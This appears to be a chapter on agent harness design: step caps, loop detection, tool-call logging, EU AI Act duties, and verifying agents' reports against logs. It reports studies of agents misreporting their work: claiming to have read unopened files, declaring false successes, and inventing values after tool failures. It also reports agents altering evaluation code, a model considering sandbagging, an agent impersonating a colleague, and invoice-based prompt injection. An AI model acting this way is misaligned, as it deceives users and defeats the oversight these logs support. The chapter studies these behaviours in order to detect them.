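A fixed cap stops an agent that is nearly finished just as it stops one that has been clicking a dead button for 20 turns. No-progress detection is meant to stop the second agent earlier. The harness in *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual agents, has a cap of 30 steps but also ends a run after five identical actions in a row. It records "got stuck" separately from reaching the cap, so a developer can see whether a higher cap could have helped.

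The rule is simple to apply, but it misses agents that are stuck without repeating an action five times in a row, such as one that alternates between two useless pages or keeps rewording the same failed search. It also produces false alarms, for example when an agent clicks "next" five times to reach page six. Checking whether anything changed is more reliable than comparing actions alone. In the BrowserForge runs described earlier, the click loops stood out because the page stayed the same after each click.

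A simple cap works even less well for an agent that waits. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A rule against repeated waiting would have prevented most of those turns, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

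Detecting a loop doesn't fix its cause. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents that noticed a problem usually made a new plan or tried again. This typically changed their next action but not the false belief behind the loop, so the loop came back in another form. Ending the run or asking a person to step in may work better than asking the same model for a new plan.

For agents that revise a piece of text, the harness can instead stop when the meaning of the draft settles down. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested this on a loop in which one model writes an answer and another criticizes it. The harness converts each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computes the distance between consecutive drafts:

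d = 1 − cos(current embedding, previous embedding)

The harness stops when the distance d stays below 0.06 for two rounds. For the question "Are both cypress and ajuga genera?", the draft grew from 16 words to 162 over four rounds, while d fell from 0.144 to 0.027 and then 0.007. The harness therefore stopped two rounds earlier than it would have under a fixed cap of six.

On 60 test questions, this rule used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality, though the test was too noisy to rule out a small one. Lower fixed caps reduced token use further on these questions. Always stopping after three rounds used 53% fewer tokens than six rounds at similar quality, and using the first draft used 86% fewer and scored slightly higher. A more elaborate version of the rule, in which a model graded each draft, used 129% more tokens than the six-round baseline.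 Shrivastava kept an unconditional cap in every version because nothing else guarantees that the loop ends.

A draft that has stopped changing may still be wrong. The method is also harder to apply to an agent that takes actions. An agent could write "next invoice processed" after each of 50 invoices and be making steady progress, while another could give a different explanation at every step and get nowhere.

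### What a cap does not bound

A cap limits the number of turns, and it is tempting to treat this as a limit on harm. Suppose each turn has an independent chance *p* of including a harmful action. The chance of at least one in *n* turns is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.5%, this comes to 11.8% over 25 turns and 63.3% over 200, so lowering the cap from 200 to 25 makes a run much safer on average. But under the same assumption, the agent is as likely to do harm on turn 3 as on turn 25, and no practical cap would stop it before turn 3. The formula also leaves out severity, since deleting one file and deleting a whole archive both count as one harmful action.

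The reduction also depends on the agent doing less work. If the job needs 200 turns and the developer splits it into eight runs of 25, the total risk is still 63.3% unless someone checks the work between runs and catches problems before they cause harm.

The numbers also depend on every turn carrying the same risk, whatever happened earlier. *MCP-SafetyBench* gives one reason to doubt this. Attacks on its agents succeeded 47.17% of the time with a cap of 10 iterations and 45.28% with a cap of 30. If every iteration carried the same independent risk, the first figure would imply a success rate of 85% over 30 full iterations. Many runs probably ended well before 30, which would explain part of the gap. Still, attacks succeeded no less often under the tighter cap, which is what we would expect if successful attacks tend to work early.

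ReInBench, a dataset introduced in *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), allows a larger test. It is built from 1,259 recorded runs of agents on desktop and web tasks. Language models proposed the annotations, which mark 1,403 errors, and three researchers checked them. In one example, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure city into the browser's address bar. The data can show whether errors are spread evenly, but they can't confirm or refute the 0.5% figure, because most errors like this one do no lasting harm.

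Errors don't seem to be spread evenly across runs. In the study, 727 runs had at least one error, which leaves 532 with none if that count is complete. If the 1,403 errors were scattered at random, only about 413 runs would have none. Longer runs and harder tasks could explain the clustering, but whatever the cause, some runs are much riskier than others.

Clustering considerably lowers the chance of harm in long runs. Suppose half of all runs have no risk of harm and the other half have a 1% chance per turn. The average is still 0.5% per turn, and the chance of harm over 25 turns is 11.1%, almost the same as without clustering. Over 200 turns it is 43.3% instead of 63.3%, because the harm is concentrated in fewer runs. The simple formula may therefore overstate how many long runs go wrong and understate the risk in the runs where harm is possible.

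Earlier recoveries in a run also seem to matter. After an agent recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agent reuses what it learned from the first recovery. Alternatively, some types of error may be easy to fix every time.

### When to bring in a person

If agents often correct themselves, interrupting them at every error wastes people's time. In ReInBench, agents recovered without help from 725 of the 1,403 errors. The recovery rate was 54.8% in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the slowest took 78 and 48. A reviewer who waits a few steps will see the agent correct many errors itself. A cap reached just after an error may stop the agent before it recovers.

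Recovery rates also depend on the model. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. Newer models may recover from a larger share, though their remaining errors could be harder to fix.

Duan and colleagues trained a system to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover. The system identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agent did not recover from, depending on the model running the agent. It did better than their other methods but still missed at least a quarter of the cases where help might be useful. They did not test interventions, so the study can't show whether stepping in at those moments would have saved the task.

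In practice, many organizations use a much simpler approach and keep runs short. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the deployed systems in the survey, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened. The teams said they deliberately gave up some capability in return for control. The survey covered 86 systems in production or pilot use, drew heavily on the researchers' own networks and relied on what developers reported. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the numbers as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

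Coding agents seem to be working longer with less human intervention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. In the longest-running sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to the findings posted in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, according to the text in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

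These long sessions are rare. The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, according to a passage quoted by the newsletter Latent Space. Minutes also don't convert neatly into steps, and a programmer using a coding agent is in a different position from a bank deploying one to its staff. The two studies can both be right, because most agents still stop often, while a few now work long enough that a ten-step limit would make them useless.

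For those longer runs, there is a good case for stopping before actions that are hard to undo instead of after a fixed number of turns. Wang and colleagues point out that the agent that was looking for Alex Turner took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two of them, renaming the account and messaging the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent. Requiring approval before each change would have interrupted the run twice, while a review every 25 actions would have interrupted it three times and might have come too late to prevent either change.

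If every harmful action in a 200-turn run needed approval and the reviewer stopped four out of five, the chance of harm per turn would fall from the earlier figure of 0.5% to 0.1%, and the chance over the whole run from 63.3% to about 18%. A cap of 25 turns lowers the risk further, to 11.8%, but leaves seven-eighths of the work undone. The four-out-of-five figure is an assumption, and a reviewer who approves requests out of habit would stop far fewer harmful actions.

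Deciding which actions need approval is harder. Sending a payment is an obvious candidate, while reading a file usually doesn't need approval. But many agents can run arbitrary commands, and a command that looks like a routine test may also delete data or send it somewhere. The harness could require approval for anything it can't classify, but this would cause more interruptions. Some harm also builds up from actions that each seem reversible, such as hundreds of small edits to a database that nobody backed up. A periodic stop still helps in these cases, as long as someone checks what has changed.

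## What a tool-call log records and what it leaves out

People checking what an agent has changed usually start with the log. The record of a tool call may contain only the tool's name and a time, or enough detail to show what the agent requested, what the tool returned and who approved the call. Many logging tools record only the name and time by default.

### A log of three calls

Suppose a company asks an agent to pay the March invoice from a supplier called Northfield. The agent starts a subagent to read the invoice and then sends the payment. With one column per tool call, the log might look like this:

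| Field | Call c1 | Call c2 | Call c3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | r71 | r72 | r71 |
| Parent call | none | c1 | none |
| Turn | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Start and end | 09:14:02–09:14:31 | 09:14:09–09:14:10 | 09:16:40–09:16:42 |
| Model | A, August version | B, May version | A, August version |
| Tool | `start_subagent` | `read_file` | `send_payment` |
| Arguments | "Find the amount due and the bank account in northfield.pdf" | northfield.pdf | Northfield; 1,840.00; account ending 2207 |
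| Result | "1,840.00, account ending 2207" | "INVOICE, March. Total due 1,840.00 …" (first 500 of 6,200 characters) | "accepted" |
| Error | none | none | none |
| Approval | not required | not required | J. Ortiz, 09:16:38 |

The log shows that the main agent never opened the invoice and got the amount and account number from the subagent, which read the file once. J. Ortiz approved the payment two seconds before it went out. If the money went to the wrong account, an investigator would start with call c2 and model B, which read the invoice.

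The parent identifier connects c2 to the payment. Without it, the log would show only that run r72 read a file in call c2. If there were a single subagent, a reader could infer the connection from the times, but with dozens running at once, they couldn't tell which subagent supplied the account number. The identifier should point to a particular call, because one run can start several subagents.

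The turn number shows how close the run came to its cap and which calls the model requested together. If two calls share a turn, the model chose the second before seeing the result of the first, so the second can't be a reaction to that result.

"No error" means only that the function finished without reporting a problem. Similarly, the approval field records who approved the payment and when, but not whether the approval screen displayed the account number.

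### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the data that programs record about their own operation. It calls the record of one operation a "span" and a whole tree of spans a "trace". In the example in OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, an agent run appears as an `invoke_agent` span, with a `chat` span under it for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call.

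OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines most of the fields in the sample log, but treats some as optional:

| Field in the sample log | Field in the conventions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `gen_ai.tool.name` | recommended |
| Call identifier | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | recommended if available |
| Error | `error.type` | required if the call ends in an error |
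| Model requested | `gen_ai.request.model`, on the model call | required if available |
| Model that answered | `gen_ai.response.model`, on the model call | recommended |
| Arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | opt-in |
| Result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | opt-in |
| Turn | none | |
| Approval | none | |

With the opt-in fields off, the Northfield log would show that an agent started a subagent, read a file and sent a payment, but not which file it read, how much it paid or to whom. In the coding assistant VS Code Copilot, for example, OpenTelemetry explains that a user has to turn on both logging and content capture.

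There are two model fields because the name a program requests can be less specific than the name of the model that generates the response. In OpenTelemetry's examples, the requested name is `gpt-4` and the response model is `gpt-4-0613`. An investigator needs the more specific name because a provider can change which version the general name refers to.

The result field covers only successful calls. For a failed call, the conventions specify an error class, such as `timeout`. If the payment service had returned "account closed in February", the harness would have to record that message elsewhere.

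The last two rows are empty because OpenTelemetry's list of field names, *Gen AI*, has no entry for a turn number or an approval. A reader can usually work out the turn by counting model calls, but can't identify an approval from the standard fields. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* similarly criticises the fields for identifying which software ran but not who authorised it or under what constraints. Developers can add their own fields, though another company's tools may not recognise them.

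The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still labelled them "Development", and had made no official release from that repository by 21 August. Field names may therefore change, and a search written for one version can miss records in another.

The conventions also allow sampling, in which a monitoring system keeps the records of only some runs. Sampling is reasonable for measuring average speed, but someone investigating payments could find that the run in question has no log.

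### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

If an agent can run commands under the same user account as the harness, it can probably edit or delete the log. It might do so without meaning to hide anything, for example by deleting a large log file when instructed to free up disk space.

Some interference also looks deliberate. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which agents modified evaluation code so that it reported success regardless of how they performed. Those agents changed the scoring, not the log, but an agent that can write to one may well be able to write to the other.

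A log can look safer than it is. In a freeCodeCamp tutorial, Daniel Nwaneri builds a ledger that adds one row per turn, and calls it append-only because the code never updates or deletes a row. But the ledger is an ordinary database file, and nothing in the table's definition prevents an edit. This hardly matters in the tutorial, because the agent has no tools and can only write text, but the same agent could change the record of its own turns if it had a tool for running commands.

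A safer design sends each record to a separate service, through an account that can add records but can't change or delete them. The agent's tools should have no access to that account's credentials.

The harness can also make later changes detectable by chaining the records together. A hash function turns a text into a short fingerprint, and in practice any change to the text produces a different fingerprint. The harness computes the fingerprint of each record from that record and the previous fingerprint:

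h(k) = H(record k, h(k − 1))

If someone alters call c2, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does c3's. But anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recompute the chain, and cutting off the last few records leaves a shorter chain that still matches. So the operator has to keep the latest fingerprint somewhere else. Chaining also can't show that a record was accurate when the harness wrote it.

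A log's contents also depend on when the harness writes to it. The pseudocode at the start logs the model's reply before executing the tools it requests. If the harness crashes during `send_payment`, the log contains a request with no result, so a reader knows the payment may have gone through. If the harness wrote to the log only after the tool returned, the same crash would leave no record of the payment. Each retry also needs its own record, because three attempts to send a payment may otherwise look like one.

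### Why truncated results destroy evidence

The Northfield log cuts off the result of c2 after 500 characters, so it includes the total but not the bank account. A reader can't tell whether the invoice gave an account ending in 2207, the subagent misread it, or someone had hidden text in the file telling an AI to use a different account. Respectively, these would mean that the company has a problem with its supplier, its model, or an attacker.

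Reopening the invoice might settle the question, if nobody has replaced the file. An original web page or search result may be gone by the next day.

The harness may also have shortened the text before the model saw it. If the subagent received only the first 500 characters, which contain no bank account, it probably invented one. If it received all 6,200, the account may be genuine. The log should therefore record what the tool returned separately from what the harness passed to the model.

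The same applies to everything else in the model's input. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent's instructions can come from the test, the harness and the model provider, which makes it hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. They also note that recognising a forbidden shortcut requires the full set of instructions and constraints. If a log records the agent's actions but not the rules it was given, a reader can't tell from the log alone that the agent broke one.

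### Actions, results and reasons

Suppose that just before c3 the model wrote, "The account matches our supplier record, so I will pay it." The log would then contain three kinds of content, which deserve different amounts of trust.

The harness ran `send_payment` with a particular amount and account, so that part of the log is direct evidence of what the agent did. The word "accepted" came from the payment service. It is probably reliable, but it could mean only that the payment was queued, and the bank could still have rejected it later. The model wrote the sentence about the supplier record, but none of the three calls looked up a supplier record. Unless the record was in the agent's instructions from the start, the model had nothing to compare the account with.

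A model's reasoning is still worth logging. Kirgis and colleagues argue that intent often appears there before it appears in any action. They cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model considered deliberately underperforming and then answered honestly. Its answers alone would not have shown that it had considered doing otherwise. Investigators can use such text as a lead, though it doesn't establish why the model acted as it did.

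Many logs contain little reasoning. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined 5,851 sessions of developers using coding agents. Only 11.5% of the sessions contained any recorded thinking, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that the logs held summaries rather than the full reasoning.

In the same sessions, the harness recorded 355,942 tool calls as they happened. The agents' final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. That figure is approximate because a language model did about half of the matching between reports and actions. Most of the missing actions were probably routine, and a report that listed every file read would be useless. But 1,148 of the calls matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents.

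### What a complete log omits

Even if the harness records every field in full and nobody can alter the log, the log will omit some of what a reviewer would want to know.

A tool call can have effects that the tool doesn't report. If an agent runs the script `cleanup.sh`, the log contains the command and whatever the script printed. The script might also delete files, contact a server, or start a program that continues after the run ends. To find those effects, an investigator needs records from the operating system, the network or the affected database.

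Tools can also return wrong information, and a log will record it as returned. If a balance lookup returns yesterday's figure, the log contains that figure with no sign that it is out of date. The incorrect item list in the pizza order was a similar case.

The log also doesn't list sources that the agent never opened. Perhaps Northfield had emailed the company a week earlier to say that its bank account had changed. A reader could use a complete log to confirm that the agent never searched the mailbox, but only if they thought to check. To someone who doesn't know about the email, the three calls look like a sensible way to pay an invoice.

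Options the agent never considered are even harder to find. It could have called Northfield to confirm the account or sent a small test payment first, but it thought of neither, so the log has no record of them. A reviewer has to think of these alternatives from their own knowledge of the job.

### Storage, secrets and personal data

Recording everything would make thin logs more complete, but it has drawbacks. OpenTelemetry recommends against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive, and because companies may need different access rules for them.

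A log's size depends heavily on how the harness stores the model's input. If it saves the full input with every model call, it repeats the earlier messages each time. The 100-turn run from the earlier token calculation has 10.4 million input tokens, or about 42 megabytes at four characters per token. Saving each message once takes about 205,000 tokens, or 0.8 megabytes. At 1,000 runs a day, six months of logs would take up about 7.6 terabytes with full inputs and 150 gigabytes with each message saved once. If the harness replaces old messages with a summary, it has to log the summary as well, or a reader can't tell what input the model received afterwards.

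Sensitive data is probably a harder problem for full logs than storage. When an agent reads a configuration file that contains a password, the password is copied into the log. The same happens with medical notes, private emails and bank details. The log can end up holding sensitive data from every system the agent uses, and often more people can read the log than can read the original systems.

freeCodeCamp's ledger avoids this by storing only a hash of the task. Identical tasks produce identical hashes, so a reader can spot repetition without seeing any personal data. But nobody can recover the task from the log, and the ledger also has no columns for the tool name, arguments or result. In the Northfield case it would show how many turns the agent took, how long they lasted and how many tokens they used, but not that it paid anyone. Hashing protects short, predictable values poorly, too.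 Someone who wants to uncover a hashed phone number can hash every possible number until one matches.

Redaction removes the sensitive parts and keeps the rest. It works best when the harness replaces a given value with the same code every time. If "account ending 2207" becomes "account X" in both c1 and c3, a reader can still see that the agent paid the account the subagent reported. Automatic redaction usually looks for patterns, so it can miss a password in an unusual format or remove an order number that resembles a bank account.

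For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the log. A company can then let its engineers see times and errors while only a few investigators can open the invoices. It can also delete the content sooner than the basic records. But some errors take a long time to surface. If Northfield complains after four months and the company deletes content after three, the log will show that a payment went out but not what the subagent read.

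### The EU AI Act's logging and oversight duties

Some organisations will also have a legal duty to keep logs. The EU AI Act requires them for "high-risk" systems, a category that depends on what a system does. Being an agent doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Annex I lists safety laws for products such as medical devices and machinery, and AI used as a safety component in these products can also count as high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered, while one that fixes code or pays invoices usually would not.

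The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations where a system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also support monitoring of the system once it is on the market, and monitoring by the organisations that use it.

Article 12 does not specifically mention tool calls, arguments or results. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, which includes some kinds of face recognition. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. *Record-Keeping*, a set of draft compliance notes from the company BAUER GROUP, goes further than the official text by presenting much the same list as the minimum for all high-risk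 systems. Still, a log without arguments or results might not meet the general requirement. If an agent rejects applicants unfairly, a list of tool names and times is unlikely to reveal it.

Articles 19 and 26, as the EU adopted them in 2024, require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A provider develops the system or markets it under its own name, and a deployer uses it professionally. The retention period should suit the system's purpose, so it may need to be longer than six months. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change it.

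Article 14 of the 2024 text requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people should be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. An iteration cap does not let them interrupt the agent, because it stops the agent at a fixed point whether or not anyone wants it to stop. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies how much of a log anyone has to read.

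None of these four articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the original date of 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems. According to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The European Union says that late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. The Omnibus also provides for the Commission to limit particular duties for some Annex I products where existing safety law offers equivalent protection, so a company making medical devices or machinery may eventually face fewer requirements under the Act.

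## Confident errors and the evidence of them in the log

Different errors in an agent's final report call for different checks. If an agent reports that it read a contract but the log contains no call that opened it, anyone who compares the report with the log can find the error. In the pizza order described earlier, the reader had to look at the cart. With the two-total invoice, the mistake was an assumption about which total the user wanted.

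| Where the evidence is | Example | Can log review catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| In the log | The agent reports reading a file that it never opened | Yes, by comparing the report with the recorded calls and results |
| Only in the world | The log lists an item as added, but the cart does not contain it | No, someone has to look at the cart |
| In an unstated assumption | The agent copies the total before tax, but the user wanted the total after tax | Only if the reader knows what the user meant |

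Comparing a report with the log works well only if the log includes tool results, not just tool names.

### Files the agent never read

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents claim to have read files they never opened. They wrote five review tasks, such as vetting 240 mathematical proofs or auditing the 100 files of a billing service, and hid a few defects in each collection. In the prompts, they asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review, but did not pressure it to lie.

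Researchers ran twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok-4.6, 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers' software counted a file as read if a tool result included at least one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 774 runs, or 67.9%. A language model then compared each agent's account of its review with the list of files it hadn't read.

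| Final report in the incomplete runs | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| No claim of a complete review, but no mention of the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Disclosure of the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two rows misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full.

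Some misleading reports contain no false statement. In one run, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true. However, compiling a file doesn't put its text into the model's input, and the agent had never opened 85 of the modules. To spot this, a reader has to know what the compile command returns to the model.

The 67.9% figure comes from large, scattered collections, which Smyth and colleagues chose partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so it doesn't describe ordinary work. The model that sorted the reports gave the same verdict in all eight repeats for 91.1% of the runs, so it was consistent, but it could still have been wrong. The count of unread files doesn't depend on that model.

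Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Harder tasks may explain some of this difference, since they could lead agents both to skip files and to miss defects.

In a separate experiment with six models, requiring agents to use subagents raised the average share of files opened from 86.9% to 97.3%. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. The number of those that were misleading fell from 276 to about 183, although their share of incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

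### Claims about actions and claims about outcomes

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found similar gaps in the coding sessions described earlier, where developers were doing real work. They extracted 20,641 claims from the agents' final reports. About 63% described an action, 32% described an outcome (such as a fixed bug), and most of the rest concerned something the agent had not done.

A reader can check an agent's claim that it took an action by looking for the matching tool call in the log. One agent reported that it had created a pull request, a proposed set of changes to shared code. The log contained calls to inspect an earlier test run and read some files, but none to create a pull request.

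Claims about outcomes take more work to check, because the reader has to find the action that verified the outcome. Another agent reported that all tests passed, although every command in its log was a text search through the test files. The log shows that the agent had no basis for the claim, but the tests might well have passed if someone had run them.

It isn't clear how common such claims are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action for 63 of them. But they drew this sample from claims that their simple matching rules could not classify, so it probably contains a larger share of doubtful claims than a typical report does.

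They also compared the reports with the plans the agents had stated beforehand. When an agent kept to its plan, its report tended to match what it had done. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log (the rank correlation was 0.55). The measure is coarse, because it reduces every action to one of six types and the median report contained only four claims. If the pattern is real, a match between report and plan is weak evidence that the report is accurate.

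### Subtracting the files opened from the files required

A short program can catch claims of reading that never happened. Suppose a company asks an agent to review six supplier contracts, c1 to c6, for clauses that renew the contract automatically. The log contains five calls:

| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| `list_files("contracts")` | six file names |
| `read_file("c1")` | full text |
| `read_file("c2")` | full text |
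| `read_file("c3")` | "permission denied" |
| `search("renewal")` | one line from c4 |

The agent then reports that it reviewed all six contracts. The check is a subtraction of sets:

required − opened = {c1, c2, c3, c4, c5, c6} − {c1, c2, c4} = {c3, c5, c6}

The program has to check results rather than requests, because the agent asked for c3 but never received it. The file listing gave the model all six names but none of the text. Under the lenient standard, c4 counts as opened because the model received one of its lines.

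The search probably also covered c5 and c6 and found nothing in them. But a contract can have a renewal clause without the word "renewal", such as one under which the agreement "continues for successive one-year terms". The agent could accurately have reported that it searched the folder for "renewal", but not that it reviewed all six contracts.

Comparing file names in `read_file` calls would have missed c4, which reached the model through a search. Smyth and colleagues avoid this by listing the lines that occur in only one file and looking for them in every tool result. Their program also counts files read by subagents. If the contract log left out a subagent that had read c5, the subtraction would wrongly list c5 as skipped. The same error could occur if the harness had pasted c5 into the instructions, or had cut the results short before writing them to the log.

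If the log is complete, a file in the missing set is one the agent didn't read, because its text never entered the model's input during the run. The agent should therefore not claim to have read everything, although skipping a file isn't always wrong, since some tasks need only a search. In the 1,140 test runs, this check would flag all 774 incomplete reviews. The agent had already disclosed the gap in 152 of them, so the check would give the user new information about the other 622.

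An empty missing set proves much less than a non-empty one. Among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. A stricter program could subtract lines instead of files, but even that would show only that the text reached the model.

Smyth and colleagues also gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to approve the proof. In the runs where it did, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The log for such a run would show that the agent had opened the right file and received every line.

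In the main experiment, agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had appeared in their input, and 1.8% of the time when it had not. Agents therefore rarely reported a defect without opening the file, and they still missed about one in six when they had seen all the evidence.

### Values that the tool did not return

An agent can also call the right tool, get nothing usable back and invent an answer. Suppose a user asks for an account balance, and the tool returns the status "ok" but puts "#Zx!!" in the balance field. If the agent replies that the balance is $4,182.30, a reader can catch the invention by comparing that number with the result in the log.

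Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested this with 16 fictional systems, including a bank and a stock database. The model had to call a tool, which always returned an unusable result. They counted a reply as dishonest if the model gave a value the result did not support, or gave a false reason for declining to answer, such as a nonexistent policy. The main results cover 688 questions about information the tool was supposed to provide.

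Gemini 2.5 Flash replied dishonestly 14.1% of the time when given an ordinary instruction to base its answer on the tool's output. The rate was 10.2% without that instruction and 24.7% with the standard prompt from CrewAI, an agent framework. The CrewAI test used a slightly different procedure, so the comparison is approximate.

The type of failure made a much larger difference:

| Tool result | Dishonest replies |
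|---|---|
| "ok", with the value redacted | 45.3% |
| "ok", with a garbled value | 23.3% |
| "ok", with an outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| "ok", with the needed field missing | 14.0% |
| "ok", with no data | 8.1% |
| "ok", but cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Server error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | 0.0% |

The test contains equal numbers of all eight failure types, so the 14.1% average depends on that mix. Without the two types that return explicit errors, the average would be 18.8%. A company whose tools usually return explicit errors would probably see a much lower rate. Three other models also became more likely to invent values when Sethi and colleagues told them to rely on the tool's output, but the breakdown by failure type comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash alone.

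Adding one instruction reduced the rate of dishonest replies from 14.1% (97 replies) to 0.9% (6 replies). The instruction required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer, and listed the kinds of result that count as a failure. Adding an instruction to verify the result, with no failure status to report, reduced the rate only to 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs an explicit alternative to answering. The status instruction helped less with CrewAI's prompt, where the rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on the eight systems held back for the final test.

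Because every tool call in the test fails, a model that always wrote "FAILED" would get a perfect score. The results therefore don't measure how often the instruction would make a model reject a good value. A developer who wants to use the instruction should also test it on successful calls.

The status line also makes the log easier to check, because a program can search for "FAILED" without interpreting the rest of the reply. Replies that left the line out contained invented values 46% to 49% of the time, so a missing line is also a warning.

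The harness could also check the result before passing it to the model. If a balance has to be a number, ordinary code can reject "#Zx!!" and return an explicit error. Sethi and colleagues suggest this approach but did not test it. The check would catch garbled, empty and redacted values, but not an out-of-date balance, which looks like any other number.

### Claims of success and the state of the system

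In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' claims of completion with the state of the system afterwards. In one example, a customer-service agent told a customer that it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database recorded neither change. This is a false success, which here means that an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system shows that it did not.

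The larger of the two datasets comes from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. It contains 9,876 runs by eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message and found 616 false successes, which is 36% of the failures but 6% of all runs. A human check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them.

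False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks could check the system's state independently, which may have made false claims less likely. However, telecom was the only domain of this kind, and it may have differed from the others in other ways.

The study's highest figure, 75.8%, comes from AppWorld, which tests agents on tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. It needs careful reading because of its denominator. The original data contained 8,190 runs from four agent designs. When agents of two of these designs finished, they always recorded "success", whatever had happened, so Advani left them out. The other two designs could record either "success" or "fail":

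| Recorded status and actual result | Runs |
|---|---|
| "success", and the task succeeded | 589 |
| "success", but the task failed | 1,425 |
| "fail", and the task failed | 454 |
| No status | 1,042 |

Subtracting the 1,425 false successes from the 2,014 "success" records gives the 589. The 75.8% is the share of false successes among the 1,879 failed runs in which the agent recorded a status. False successes make up 41% of all runs for these two designs, and 49% of failures if the 1,042 runs without a status also count as failures. For a user who sees "success", the most relevant figure is the 71% of "success" records that are false (1,425 of 2,014).

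We can't infer much about current agents from any of these figures. The four AppWorld models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all far weaker than the models in the file-review study.

A log reader could have caught some of these failures without looking at the system. Advani found that the false successes in AppWorld often involved many calls that read information and few or none that changed anything. If the task was to pay a friend and the log contains no payment call, the agent can't have done it. But a payment call with the result "ok" would not prove that the agent had completed the task. The study doesn't report how many of the false successes could be identified from the log alone and how many required checking the system.

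### The Replit database deletion

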